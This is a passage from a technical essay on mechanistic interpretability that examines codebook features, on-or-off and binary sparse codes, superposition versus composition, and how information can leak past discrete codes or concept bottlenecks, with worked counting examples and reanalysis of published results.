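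The stronger version is weaker evidence for features as points than it seems. A codebook never selects the same code twice, so eight copies of v give 8·v, a strength that never occurs in normal use. Under the points view, 8·v should have no meaning, yet it produced the most reliable steering. The milder version keeps every strength at 1, but its effects were smaller. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 texts per condition. If there were 40, the number of texts about songs rose only from 8 to 13, which could easily be chance.

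In the TinyStories model, the milder version worked well. The share of stories mentioning dragons rose from 2.5% to 65%, flowers from 0% to 90% and fire from 2.5% to 100%. But the stories were often incoherent, and their topics were identified only by a simple word search. Even without steering, 40% of stories counted as being about princesses, perhaps because the search terms included "king", which also occurs inside words like "looking".

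Tamkin and colleagues' original steering experiments covered only topics. In the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, they also report steering the gender of pronouns.

Steering works with both points and directions, so it does not show whether features are points or directions. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a direction, as described earlier, and had to choose how strongly to apply it. Codebooks are more convenient because this choice is unnecessary when each code keeps its usual strength.

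### Does an ordinary network use points?

So far, every network in these experiments had changed to suit its codebooks. To see how much this mattered, Tamkin and colleagues also froze the original networks and trained only the codes. The table shows next-token accuracy for the language models and valid transitions for TokFSM, all with attention codebooks:

| Training | TinyStories, 1 layer | TokFSM, 4 layers | WikiText, 24 layers |
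|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no codebooks | 59.3% (56.2% before finetuning) | 96.8% | 50.5% |
| Network and codes, from a trained network | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Network and codes, from random weights | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Codes only, to predict tokens | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Codes only, to rebuild activation vectors | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

The larger language model keeps most of its accuracy (46.2%) if it can adapt to the points, but drops to 31.2% if it can't. The first result shows that a network can learn to use sums of points. Preventing the model from adapting is closer to a test of whether an ordinary network already uses them, and this network did not work well with these points.

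The drop in accuracy does not prove that ordinary networks use directions. Eight codes per head may have been too few, cosine similarity may have picked the wrong ones, or small errors may have built up over 24 layers. A fairer test would give the frozen network eight codes per head, let their strengths vary, and measure how much accuracy returned. Without this comparison, we cannot tell how much of the drop came from fixing the strengths.

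The training of the codes may also have been far from optimal. The TinyStories model predicted tokens better with codes trained only to rebuild activation vectors than with codes trained for prediction itself. Ideal training for prediction would do at least as well on the training data, because it could have chosen the same codes. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not tune every variant thoroughly, so 31.2% is best read as a lower limit on what frozen networks can do with points.

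An explanation of a codebook network applies to that network, which differs from the original. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to understand a model already in use. It matters less to someone willing to use the codebook model instead and accept some loss of accuracy and speed.

### What followed

These results date from 2023, and the models were small even then. In April 2026, Gao, Meng and colleagues still called the behavior of codebook features at larger scales an open question (*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*).

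Some later work applies codebooks without changing the model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains an encoder that assigns each activation vector of a frozen language model to its nearest code, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from that code. The codes therefore describe the original network, but the network still runs on its own activation vectors. Its predictions don't get worse when the codes leave something out, so omissions are easier to overlook. Quirke and colleagues also left the model unchanged and applied the on-or-off rule to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input.

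*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) gives another example of codes that stand for whole states of affairs. The word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and a different code in a positive one. Tokens that shared a code tended to come from texts with the same label, with a purity of 0.60 to 0.76 (1 would be perfect). Like the state-plus-digit codes, these codes seem to combine two features that one might prefer to have separately.

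Discrete codes are not always interpretable. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) examined a different kind of codebook, in a system that learns to act by predicting its environment. Of 477 codes, only a handful consistently matched the same kind of image content.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, also trained networks to be interpretable, but without the fixed points. They objected that codebooks alter the architecture, slow the model down and are supported mostly by qualitative evidence. The last objection is a little harsh, given the precision measurements and code swaps. Their method keeps only the k most relevant units in each group active during training, and removes this restriction when the model is in use. In small models trained on TinyStories, this made individual neurons more specialised,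 although overall activity became less sparse.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) restricts the connections between neurons. The parts of the network needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) divides a model into many small networks, only a few of which are active for any input. It reports that the model predicts text better than GPT-2 and has more interpretable features than those found by sparse autoencoders.

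Neither result compares points with directions, but both show that a network can be made easier to read without holding the strength of its features constant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more cautious about training for interpretable activations in general, reporting that many attempts have produced models that perform worse than ordinary ones and still allow superposition to "sneak through".

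## Is a sum of points still superposition?

Suppose a layer has to represent objects that come in three colours, four shapes and five sizes. If only one code can be active at a time, each code must stand for a whole object, such as "small red square", and the codebook needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 codes. If three codes can be active, one each for colour, shape and size, the codebook needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. Adding a sixth size then takes one new code instead of twelve.

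When three codes are active, they add up to a single vector and can interfere with one another. Using several active points at once describes the world more compactly than using one, but makes the features harder to read.

### Composition against superposition

Olah (2023, *Distributed Representations*) distinguishes superposition from composition, which means describing an object by combining independent features, such as colour and shape. Olah argues that the two compete for the same space, though researchers often conflate them when they say that a network spreads information across many neurons.

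The argument is a matter of counting, and it is simplest for neurons that are either on or off. Ten such neurons have 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of activity. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so ten neurons have room for only ten features. If just one feature occurs at a time, each pattern can stand for a different one, and there is room for 1,024. The same count gives a ceiling for the cases in between:

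| Features present at once | Most features that ten neurons can tell apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 14 |
| any number | 10 |

For example, 1,024 patterns are enough for the 990 pairs that 45 features make, but not for the 1,035 pairs that 46 make. Olah calls the middle of this range "limited composition". Most combinations of sparse features rarely occur, which leaves patterns free for other features.

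Activation vectors can take more than two values per neuron, but the trade-off remains. The 60 whole-object codes fit into two dimensions if they sit six degrees apart around a circle. Neighbouring codes then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but they don't interfere, because only one code is ever active and the layer's output matches it exactly. This is still superposition, and an extreme case of it, because 60 features share two dimensions.

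This arrangement limits what the next layer can detect. A weighted sum with a threshold cuts the circle along a straight line, so it can only pick out an unbroken arc. If the codes are ordered by colour, then shape, then size, the red objects form one arc of 20 codes, which a threshold can detect. The squares form three separate arcs, one within each colour, so no threshold can detect them all without including other shapes.

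With 60 dimensions, each object's code can be at right angles to all the others, and a single neuron in the next layer can select any set of objects. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. This is impossible if colours and shapes have separate codes. The neuron's weights for black, white, circle and triangle would have to add up to more than twice its threshold for it to fire in the first two cases, but to at most twice its threshold for it not to fire in the other two.

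Olah also points out that a linear readout for "red" works on whole-object codes, even though none of them stands for red.

Composition has its own weakness when there are several objects, because it doesn't record which properties belong together. A small red circle beside a large blue square activates six of the 12 codes. A small blue circle beside a large red square activates the same six, and so do two other scenes. All four scenes produce the same vector, so no decoder can distinguish them. The 60 codes could distinguish them, because each scene would activate a different pair. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which refer to an object without describing it. A network might use them to keep track of which properties belong together. Some codes in a codebook might then match no property of the input, and a researcher looking for meaningful vectors could overlook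 them.

### Finding the active codes

Codes can overlap without harm if they are never active together. An object has only one colour, so the three colour codes can share a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The four shapes can share a second plane as the corners of a square, and the five sizes a third as the corners of a pentagon, so the twelve codes fit into six dimensions. Olah describes a similar code for coloured shapes, where colours overlap only with other colours and shapes only with other shapes.

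The selection rule for codebooks, which keeps the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation vector, picks the correct codes for every object in this arrangement. The three correct codes each have a similarity of 0.58, and the next most similar code, a neighbouring size, has 0.18.

The rule can fail when a code lies between two others that do occur together, as "question" did in the toy codebook. The same problem arises with these three codes:

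- red: (1, 0)
- square: (0, 1)
- large: (0.8, 0.6)

A red square of ordinary size gives (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to "large" but only 0.71 to "red" and to "square". The two most similar codes therefore include "large" and leave out either "red" or "square".

A greedy method chooses one code at a time, subtracting each choice before it looks for the next. Here its first choice is already wrong. Subtracting "large" leaves (0.2, 0.4), and the best match for that among the other two codes is "square", so the method reports a large square. Only a search over all pairs gets the right answer:

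| Pair | Sum | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| red and square | (1, 1) | 0 |
| square and large | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.63 |
| red and large | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.89 |

Such a search quickly becomes infeasible. Tamkin and colleagues used codebooks of 10,000 codes with eight active per attention head, which allows about 2.5 × 10^27 sets. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would take about 80 billion years to check them all for one head and one token.

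Fixed strengths do have one advantage, which is that a researcher can see when something is wrong. If strengths can vary, 1.25 × large + 0.25 × square equals (1, 1) exactly. These strengths add up to 1.5, compared with 2 for "red" and "square", so basis pursuit, which minimizes the total strength, would also choose the wrong pair. Because the reconstruction would be perfect, it wouldn't reveal the mistake. With fixed strengths, the wrong pair misses the vector by at least 0.63.

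When a codebook is part of the network, a researcher's task is easier than the example suggests. The codebook selects the codes itself rather than inferring which ones were added earlier, and the layer passes on exactly those codes, so a researcher can keep a list of them. The codebook could still pass on "large square" when earlier parts of the network had computed "red square". The next layer also receives only the sum, without the list.

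Even a correct list of codes can be hard to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues consider the possibility that a combination means something its parts do not. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 for cars. Twelve codes taken three at a time make 220 combinations. Only 60 of them describe an object with one colour, one shape and one size, so the other 160 could have other meanings.

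Tamkin and colleagues think selection by cosine similarity is too simple to support much of this, and add that dictionaries with variable strengths raise the same worry. The first point is only partly reassuring. If codes 1, 2 and 3 are at right angles to each other, the sum of codes 1 and 2 is most similar to those two codes, so the rule easily selects them. The rule does little to prevent a network from using combinations this way, and whether the network does so depends on what training rewards.

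### One code per head, many in the stream

Codes are still summed when each codebook allows only one active code (k = 1), because every attention head has its own codebook and all the heads add their results to the same running sum, the residual stream. The larger language model that Tamkin and colleagues studied has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so at k = 1 each layer would add 16 codes per token and the whole model would add 384. The stream also contains the token's initial vector and the MLP outputs.

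All 16 codes from one layer can usually be recovered from that layer's contribution alone. Each code is a list of 64 numbers, because the heads divide the layer's 1,024 numbers equally. A table of weights converts these 16 × 64 numbers into the 1,024 that the layer adds to the stream, and this conversion is usually reversible. But the stream adds the contributions of all 24 layers together. The layers write 24,576 numbers into 1,024 places, so overlap is almost inevitable.

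For a rough estimate, suppose that all codes have length 1 and point in random directions in the stream. A linear readout for one code then gives 1 from the code itself, with a typical error of about √(15/1,024) = 0.12 from the other 15 codes in the first layer. By the end of the model there are 383 other codes, and the typical error is 0.61, which is larger than the distance of 0.5 to a threshold halfway between absent and present. Training can do better than random directions, for example by keeping codes apart when a later layer needs to distinguish them, but it has to do so across all the codebooks at once.

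A codebook fixes how strongly a head writes each code, but the strength that later layers receive depends on everything else in the stream. Each component of a transformer normalises the stream before reading it, which roughly means scaling it to a standard length. The sum of 16 codes of length 1 at right angles to each other has length 4, so after scaling, each code has a quarter of the standard length. The sum of 384 such codes has a length of almost 20, so each code is scaled to about a twentieth of the standard length.

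### One code per token

A researcher can avoid sums by describing a token's whole activation vector with one code. Two methods do this without changing the language model.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* looks at how information changes between two layers of BERT and RoBERTa, older models that the researchers used to classify text. An encoder slightly adjusts each vector from layer 8 and assigns it to one of 400 codes, each of which is a running average of the vectors assigned to it. A decoder, a small transformer, then predicts the vectors in layer 12. During training, the method picks at random from the five nearest codes, favouring the closest, which keeps more of the codes in use.

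*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* works within the last layer and always uses the nearest code. After training, the researchers average the encoded vectors that share a code and interpret the group by its most frequent words. In news articles, for example, one group contained baseball players and another football clubs.

| | Cross-layer method | Last-layer method |
|---|---|---|
| What the decoder predicts | vectors in a higher layer | the original vector |
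| What the decoder receives | codes and lower-layer vectors | one code |
| Main baselines | clustering, a single-layer version, sparse autoencoders | two kinds of clustering |
| Settings where it had the largest effect | 5 of 12 | 6 of 9 in the main comparison |

The last row comes from similar tests. Both methods remove a code's direction from the vector used for classification and measure the effect. The cross-layer study removes the code of the word that mattered most to the model's decision, then measures how well a small classifier still predicts the label. On film reviews, this reduced accuracy with RoBERTa's vector from 88% to 6%. Guessing between positive and negative would give 50%, so the removal must have reversed most answers, whereas erasing the information would only have reduced accuracy to chance.

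Some of the effect was not specific to the right code. RoBERTa's codes for news articles had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to one another, so removing any one of them also removed much of what they all shared. Removing the right code reduced accuracy from 73% to 10%, but removing a code that belonged to other words also reduced it, to 29%. Removing the right code had the larger effect in eight of nine such comparisons.

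The last-layer study measures the change in the model's confidence instead. Codes often had only a small lead over clustering. For RoBERTa on news, the change was 0.726 with codes and 0.718 and 0.722 with the two kinds of clustering. The clearest advantage of codes is that they need less memory. For 500,000 vectors, they needed 2.5 GB, compared with 17.5 GB for K-means, a standard clustering method. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of vectors, needed 229 GB for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

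Both studies also found that removing sparse autoencoder features usually had less effect than removing codes, especially in newer models that generate text. In the last-layer study, removing a code from a Qwen model changed its confidence on film reviews by 0.30, while removing an autoencoder feature changed it by 0.06. But that comparison used only the strongest feature for each token. If a code represents "red square" and a feature represents only "red", removing the feature leaves the square, so the code's larger effect does not make it a better explanation. This objection is weaker against the cross-layer study, which removed ten autoencoder features at once and still found almost no effect in Llama and Qwen models.

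The best evidence that people can use single codes is a small experiment in the cross-layer study. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, but not the sentences, and guessed whether the model had judged each one positive or negative. They matched the model's judgment 78% of the time with codes and 54% with clustering. This is a good result, but a judgment with two possible outcomes requires only one bit of information, far less than a description of everything in an activation vector.

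A choice among 400 codes conveys at most 8.6 bits per token. On film reviews, the cross-layer method used its codes so unevenly that they conveyed only as much information as about 139 equally common codes, or 7.1 bits. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 codes raised that number only to 185. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the code cannot identify the word, let alone its context.

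The cross-layer decoder also reads the lower-layer vectors directly, which makes up for the missing detail. Without this direct input, the codes had less effect on the classifier in seven of nine settings and were more alike in eight. The method seems to find better codes when they don't have to contain all the information, but they then capture only part of what passes between the two layers.

Assigning each token a single code also hides how features combine. One film review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando's godfather, but the model wrongly judged the review negative. The relevant code grouped words such as "parody", "fake" and "ripped". The study concludes that the model associates imitation with criticism. That may be right, but one code per token cannot show whether the model activated separate features for imitation and criticism or a single feature that combines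 them.

### Cutting the vector into pieces

Product quantisation falls between using one code and using a free sum of codes. It cuts the activation vector into pieces of equal length, gives each piece its own codebook and activates one code from each codebook. Codes for different pieces cannot overlap, because each code is zero outside its own piece. If a layer kept colour in one piece, shape in another and size in a third, 12 codes would describe all 60 objects without interference. With 16 pieces and 10,000 codes for each, the 160,000 stored codes can form 10^64 different vectors.

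Attention heads already divide a layer's output in this way. If each head has one active code, the combined output of the 16 heads is product-quantised until the next weight matrix mixes the pieces and adds them to the residual stream.

Tamkin and colleagues borrowed the idea for the grouped MLP codebooks of their larger model. But they activated 64 codes in each group, so each active code could still overlap with the 63 others active in its group. The grouping may explain only a small part of the gain in accuracy over an undivided codebook, because they also trained the grouped model's codes with a learning rate ten times higher, which they report improved its accuracy by 4–5%.

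Product quantisation works best if features happen to line up with the pieces. Suppose a layer has two neurons and each is a piece. The first neuron is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Turning all the vectors by 45 degrees keeps the features at right angles but changes what each piece contains:

| Object | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
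| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the turn, the first piece needs two codes, one for "red" and one for "blue". Afterwards it needs three: 1.41 means "red circle", −1.41 means "blue square", and 0 means "red square or blue circle". The pieces still describe every object correctly, but their codes now stand for combinations, and the code 0 is polysemantic. A frozen network cannot line its features up with the pieces. A network that trains together with its codebooks could learn to do so, but features that share a piece and occur together would still need either combined codes or another sum.

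A sum of points is still superposition, but a restricted form of it. A head with 10,000 codes of 64 numbers each has far more codes than dimensions, whether or not their strengths can vary. Fixing the strengths limits the head to a finite set of outputs, and a researcher can use the codebook's list to see which codes produced each one. The next layer receives only the sum. The amount of interference there depends on which codes are active together, and fixing the strengths does not control that.

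## Do on-or-off codes stop information from being smuggled?

Holding a code's strength constant removes one place where a network could hide information. But the choice of which codes to turn on can carry a lot of information by itself. If k of m codes are on, that choice can carry up to log2(m choose k) bits, where "m choose k" is the number of ways to pick k codes from m. Tamkin and colleagues worked this out for a codebook of 10,000 codes. The table adds what the strengths could carry if they varied and later layers could distinguish 256 levels (eight bits) of each:

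| Active codes (k) | Bits from the choice of codes | Extra bits from eight-bit strengths | Strengths' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| 8 | 91 | 64 | 41% |
| 100 | 804 | 800 | 50% |

In these cases, fixing the strengths removes at most half of the capacity.

Tamkin and colleagues say that their codebooks transmit much less information than a vector of 1,024 four-bit numbers, which carries 4,096 bits. This is true of one codebook with up to 100 active codes, but not of every model they trained. Each layer of their larger language model has 16 attention heads with a codebook each. With k = 8 active codes per head, the layer can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token. With k = 64, each head can transmit 554 bits and the layer about 8,900, more than twice the 4,096 bits in the vector.

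The grouped MLP codebook, with 16 groups and 64 active codes in each, has the same total if every group has 10,000 codes. Tamkin and colleagues describe the groups' codebooks as smaller, so the real figure may be lower. Even if the groups split 10,000 codes, with 625 each, the total would be about 4,700 bits. The larger model lost the least accuracy with these two high-capacity designs.

These figures are upper limits, which a network reaches only if it uses all combinations of codes equally often. In the one-layer model trained on children's stories, a few codes were active extremely often and most hardly ever. Bits also count as smuggled only if the codes' descriptions leave them out. In the experiment with the 100-state machine, 10,000 codes would have been enough to give every pair of successive states its own code, so that each code also recorded the previous state. But no MLP codebook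 used more than 1,027 codes, which can carry 10 bits, compared with the 6.6 needed to identify a state.

### The length of a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits for a related purpose. They imagine using a sparse autoencoder to send activation vectors to a friend. The sender has to transmit the codes themselves only once, so with enough vectors almost all of the message consists of lists of active codes and their strengths. With k active codes out of m and B bits per strength, the list for one vector takes at most about

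k·(B + log2 m) bits

Among dictionaries that rebuild the vectors equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest message, not the one with the fewest active codes.

Their main example is a dictionary of 25,000 codes for GPT-2, with 65 active per token and seven bits per strength. Its message takes 1,405 bits: 950 for the codes and 455 for the strengths. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, at seven bits each, would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, every possible text of 128 tokens could have its own code. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives 2,006, because the seven bits for the strength should be added to the 1,999 bits for the code, not multiplied by them. The dictionary still has the shortest message, though by a smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

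On-or-off codes need no bits for strengths, so a 1,405-bit message could specify 96 active codes instead of 65. With the same k, an on-or-off dictionary therefore uses fewer bits than one that also records strengths, and it would be surprising if it rebuilt the vectors equally well.

Using as few active codes as possible also encourages codes that combine features. Suppose that "month name" and "French text" are each present on 10% of tokens, independently. With one on-or-off code for each, the average token has 0.2 active codes and the message takes 0.938 bits. Adding a third code for tokens with both features, and using the first two only when a feature occurs alone, lowers the average to 0.19 active codes but lengthens the message to 0.954 bits. If the features occurred together on 9% of tokens, the third code would shorten the message from 0.938 to 0.598 bits. Minimising the number of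 active codes would therefore add the third code in both cases, while minimising description length would add it only in the second.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits. The dictionary with the shortest messages had codes for strokes that several digits share. Sparser dictionaries had codes that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had codes for small fragments. Recording each code's strength with about five bits, or 32 levels, hardly changed the error. An on-or-off dictionary would have to drop the detail in these levels or use more codes to store it.

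### Where else the information can go

A network with on-or-off codes could still smuggle information in combinations of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that an interpretable dictionary must have "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several active codes is the sum of their separate explanations. Giving each code a fixed strength doesn't guarantee this. Eight active codes form 28 pairs and 56 triples, any of which could have a meaning that its codes lack individually, and choosing codes by cosine similarity does little to prevent this.

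A single code can also stand for several features, and Tamkin and colleagues found such codes in their own models. They suggest that a larger codebook or a value of k that varies from token to token might help, but they say it is unclear whether either would solve the problem. They add that codes with variable strengths can fail in the same way.

They also argue that a point can hold only one bit, which records whether a feature is present. A code carries at most one bit per token, and only if it is on for half of all tokens. A code that is on for one token in a thousand carries about 0.011 bits per token, so one code that is on half the time can carry as much as 88 rare ones. A researcher who explains thousands of rare codes but ignores a handful of very frequent ones could miss much of the information.

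A network can also spread information over neighbouring tokens, as with the codes that were active next to the relevant word instead of on it. The limit of k codes applies to each token separately, and attention can later combine codes from many tokens. The meaning of a layer's codes can also depend on their position in the sequence. In the state-machine network, state codes and state-plus-digit codes alternated in the same layers.

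The most information can bypass the codes through parts of the network that have no codebook. When Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks only on the attention heads, the MLPs still added ordinary continuous vectors to the residual stream. In the larger language model, each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers and can carry 16,384 bits at 16-bit precision, compared with 1,456 bits for the attention codebooks in the same layer at k = 8. The topic-steering experiments used this model. Its codes affect what it writes, but describing them leaves out whatever the MLPs pass on.

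The state-machine results suggest that this route matters, because the network made far more impossible moves once its MLPs also had to choose a single code. The continuous MLPs may have been carrying information that single codes could not, although the drop in performance could have other causes, such as harder training.

### Yes-or-no concepts can leak too

Concept bottleneck models predict a label from judgments about named concepts. They allow cleaner tests of smuggling than language models do because the researcher chooses the concepts.

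Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained such a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "this is a four" and "this is a five", and they removed all fours and fives from the images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so the correct concept labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd. The researchers trained the concept predictor first, so it could not adapt to the task, and then trained a second network to predict the label from the two probabilities. This network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

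The probabilities were informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, fours and other digits. A seven and a six can both be clearly not a four and still get different probabilities. Together, the two probabilities preserved much of the images' main dimension of variation, which was enough on its own to predict with 86% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even.

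Rounding these probabilities to yes or no would have removed the leak, because every answer would have been no. But yes-or-no answers are not always so empty. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of images and asking which side each image was on. They then predicted odd or even from the answers:

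| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the images reached 99%. With 100 concepts, the yes-or-no answers kept two thirds of the probabilities' advantage over guessing.

Under the earlier definition, these yes-or-no answers contain no smuggled information, since each means exactly what its question asks. Ragkousis and Parbhoo likewise count as leakage only the information that soft judgments add to hard ones, so hard judgments have no leakage by construction. Yet the network can classify a digit as odd or even from the combination of 100 answers to questions unrelated to oddness, and a person who read the list would not understand how.

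*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* found a more favourable result for hard (yes-or-no) judgments. On two artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the label, probabilities gave high accuracy, but hard judgments gave about 50%, as expected if nothing leaks. Whether hard judgments leak therefore seems to depend on the data and the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues expect leakage when the data vary along only a few dimensions, as images of digits do. Language varies in many more ways, but a codebook also has thousands of codes, not 100.

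Hard, yes-or-no concepts can lower accuracy when they leave out information that the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues used a task with three independent random numbers, where the label is whether at least two of them are positive. They gave a model concepts for only the first two numbers. If correct yes-or-no answers for those two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number and the model can only guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A model with two soft concepts, trained together with its label predictor, exceeded 90% because the strengths of those concepts also carried information about the third number.

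Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an insufficient set of concepts as one of two reasons why soft concepts predict labels better. They add that the concepts also become less accurate and harder to correct by hand. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), their remedy keeps the concepts hard and adds a hard side-channel where the model can learn the missing information explicitly. This keeps that information out of the named concepts, but someone still has to find out what the side-channel means.

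### Binary codes for a language model

Something similar may have happened when Quirke and colleagues made the codes of sparse autoencoders and transcoders binary to remove a common kind of polysemanticity. For example, one transcoder code with variable strengths responded to comments inside Python programs in the top 70% of its range, but to many other kinds of text when it was weakly active. If every active code has a strength of 1, there are no weak activations to carry other meanings.

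Their method selects the k codes with the highest values, as TopK does, and then sets each positive value to 1. Most experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. They trained three copies of each design from different random starts and used several values of k up to 128.

They scored 100 codes in each of four layers. For each code, a larger language model wrote an explanation from examples of where the code was active, then used the explanation to predict where else it would be active. The model judged whole passages in a "detection" test and a highlighted token in a "fuzzing" test. The score, F1, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

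Binary transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on the fuzzing test in all four layers and at every k when every code counted equally, but they often did worse when codes were weighted by how often they were active. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the language model's original components with transcoders, the binary ones also increased its prediction error more than the ordinary ones did.

A few very frequent codes explain the difference between the two averages. In layer 9, the most frequent binary code was active on more than half of all tokens, and Quirke and colleagues could not find a meaning for it. No code with variable strengths was active on more than 10% of tokens. For example, if 99 codes are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one more is active on 60% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.896, but the average weighted by frequency is 0.749.

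The weighted average is more relevant to smuggling because it estimates how well we can explain a typical active code. In the plain average, many rare, clear codes can outweigh one that helps to describe most tokens. Quirke and colleagues proposed that information from the weak activations had moved into the frequent codes. They could not recommend binary codes for most purposes.

Both averages probably overestimate how well people understand the codes. One binary code got a perfect score with the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", although it was active on many such words and inactive on others in the same passages. The test missed this because its inactive examples were chosen at random and seldom contained the word. If later layers use the difference between the two kinds of "search", the code smuggles information even though it is only on or off.

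Sparse probing gave better results for binary codes. This test trains simple classifiers to recognise a concept from a few codes. The scores for transcoders with and without fine-tuning were:

| Transcoder | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable strengths | 69.4 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
| On or off | 64.5 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 76.4 |
| Variable strengths, fine-tuned | 69.1 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
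| On or off, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' results, binary codes did better than ordinary ones in three of the four layers, both before and after fine-tuning. However, they write that binary codes did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. A variant that divides the codes into k groups and turns on at most one code in each group did at least as well as ordinary codes in every layer, even without fine-tuning.

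They also ran one experiment on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with k = 32. Here binary codes had the higher score on all four measures:

| Score | On or off | Variable strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, codes counted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, codes counted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

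This comparison used a single random start, so it may not be reliable. But binary codes had often scored worse on weighted fuzzing in the small model, and here they scored much better. Quirke and colleagues also trained the larger model's transcoders with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the two experiments differed in more than model size.

### Is polysemanticity impossible to remove?

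Quirke and colleagues suspect that polysemanticity cannot be eliminated, though they say they cannot prove it. After they removed it from weak activations, it seemed to come back in frequent codes. They connect this to Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is irreducibly holistic. Transcoders for two small language models, trained on one collection of text, are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the frequent codes have other possible explanations.

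The choice of k is one of them. Suppose k is 32 and a token has only 20 features worth describing. A transcoder with variable strengths can choose 12 more codes and give them strengths close to zero, but a binary one must add each of the 12 at full strength or leave it off. The method leaves a code off if its value is negative, but the training loss measures only the error in the output, so there is no reward for leaving a place empty. Codes that add something most tokens have in common would be a natural way to fill the spare places. Replacing the limit shared by all tokens with a penalty for each active code would test this.

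Quirke and colleagues tested whether poorly explained codes mattered. They sorted one layer's binary codes by explanation score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations and switched off one group at a time. Two groups with very high scores had a larger effect on the model's predictions, and nearly all the others had about the same effect, so the poorly explained codes also affected the predictions. However, switching off a code that is nearly always on shifts almost every output, which can hurt the predictions even if the code carries almost no information. Replacing the code with its average value would show how much of the harm comes from lost information.

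Some of the transcoders and autoencoders also had many dead codes, which are never active. If half of a dictionary's codes are dead, the other half have to cover all the features, so more of them may have to represent several features each. Training binary autoencoders with the usual optimiser left almost all of their codes unused, so Quirke and colleagues switched to a different optimiser. Better training might therefore produce clearer codes without any change to the on-or-off rule.

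The size of the dictionary matters in the same way. A binary dictionary may need more codes than an ordinary one, because it can't use one code at different strengths. With unlimited codes, it could assign each input its own. Each code would then have exactly one meaning, but the dictionary would explain nothing. A large enough dictionary can therefore always remove polysemanticity, but this matters only if the dictionary is still small enough to be useful. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that the best size for binary codes might be too large to train in practice.

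Their favoured design also had a route around the codes. It was a skip-transcoder, which adds a second term to its output:

output = (sum of active codes) + W·x + constants

The term W·x, where x is the component's input and W is a table of weights, is continuous and doesn't pass through any code. Even if every binary code had a single clear meaning, descriptions of the codes would not cover the information in this term.

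### A binary autoencoder with a different penalty

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, report better results for binary codes. They found no overly frequent codes and say that their autoencoder lost no more information than the ordinary autoencoders they compared it with. They tested it on two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

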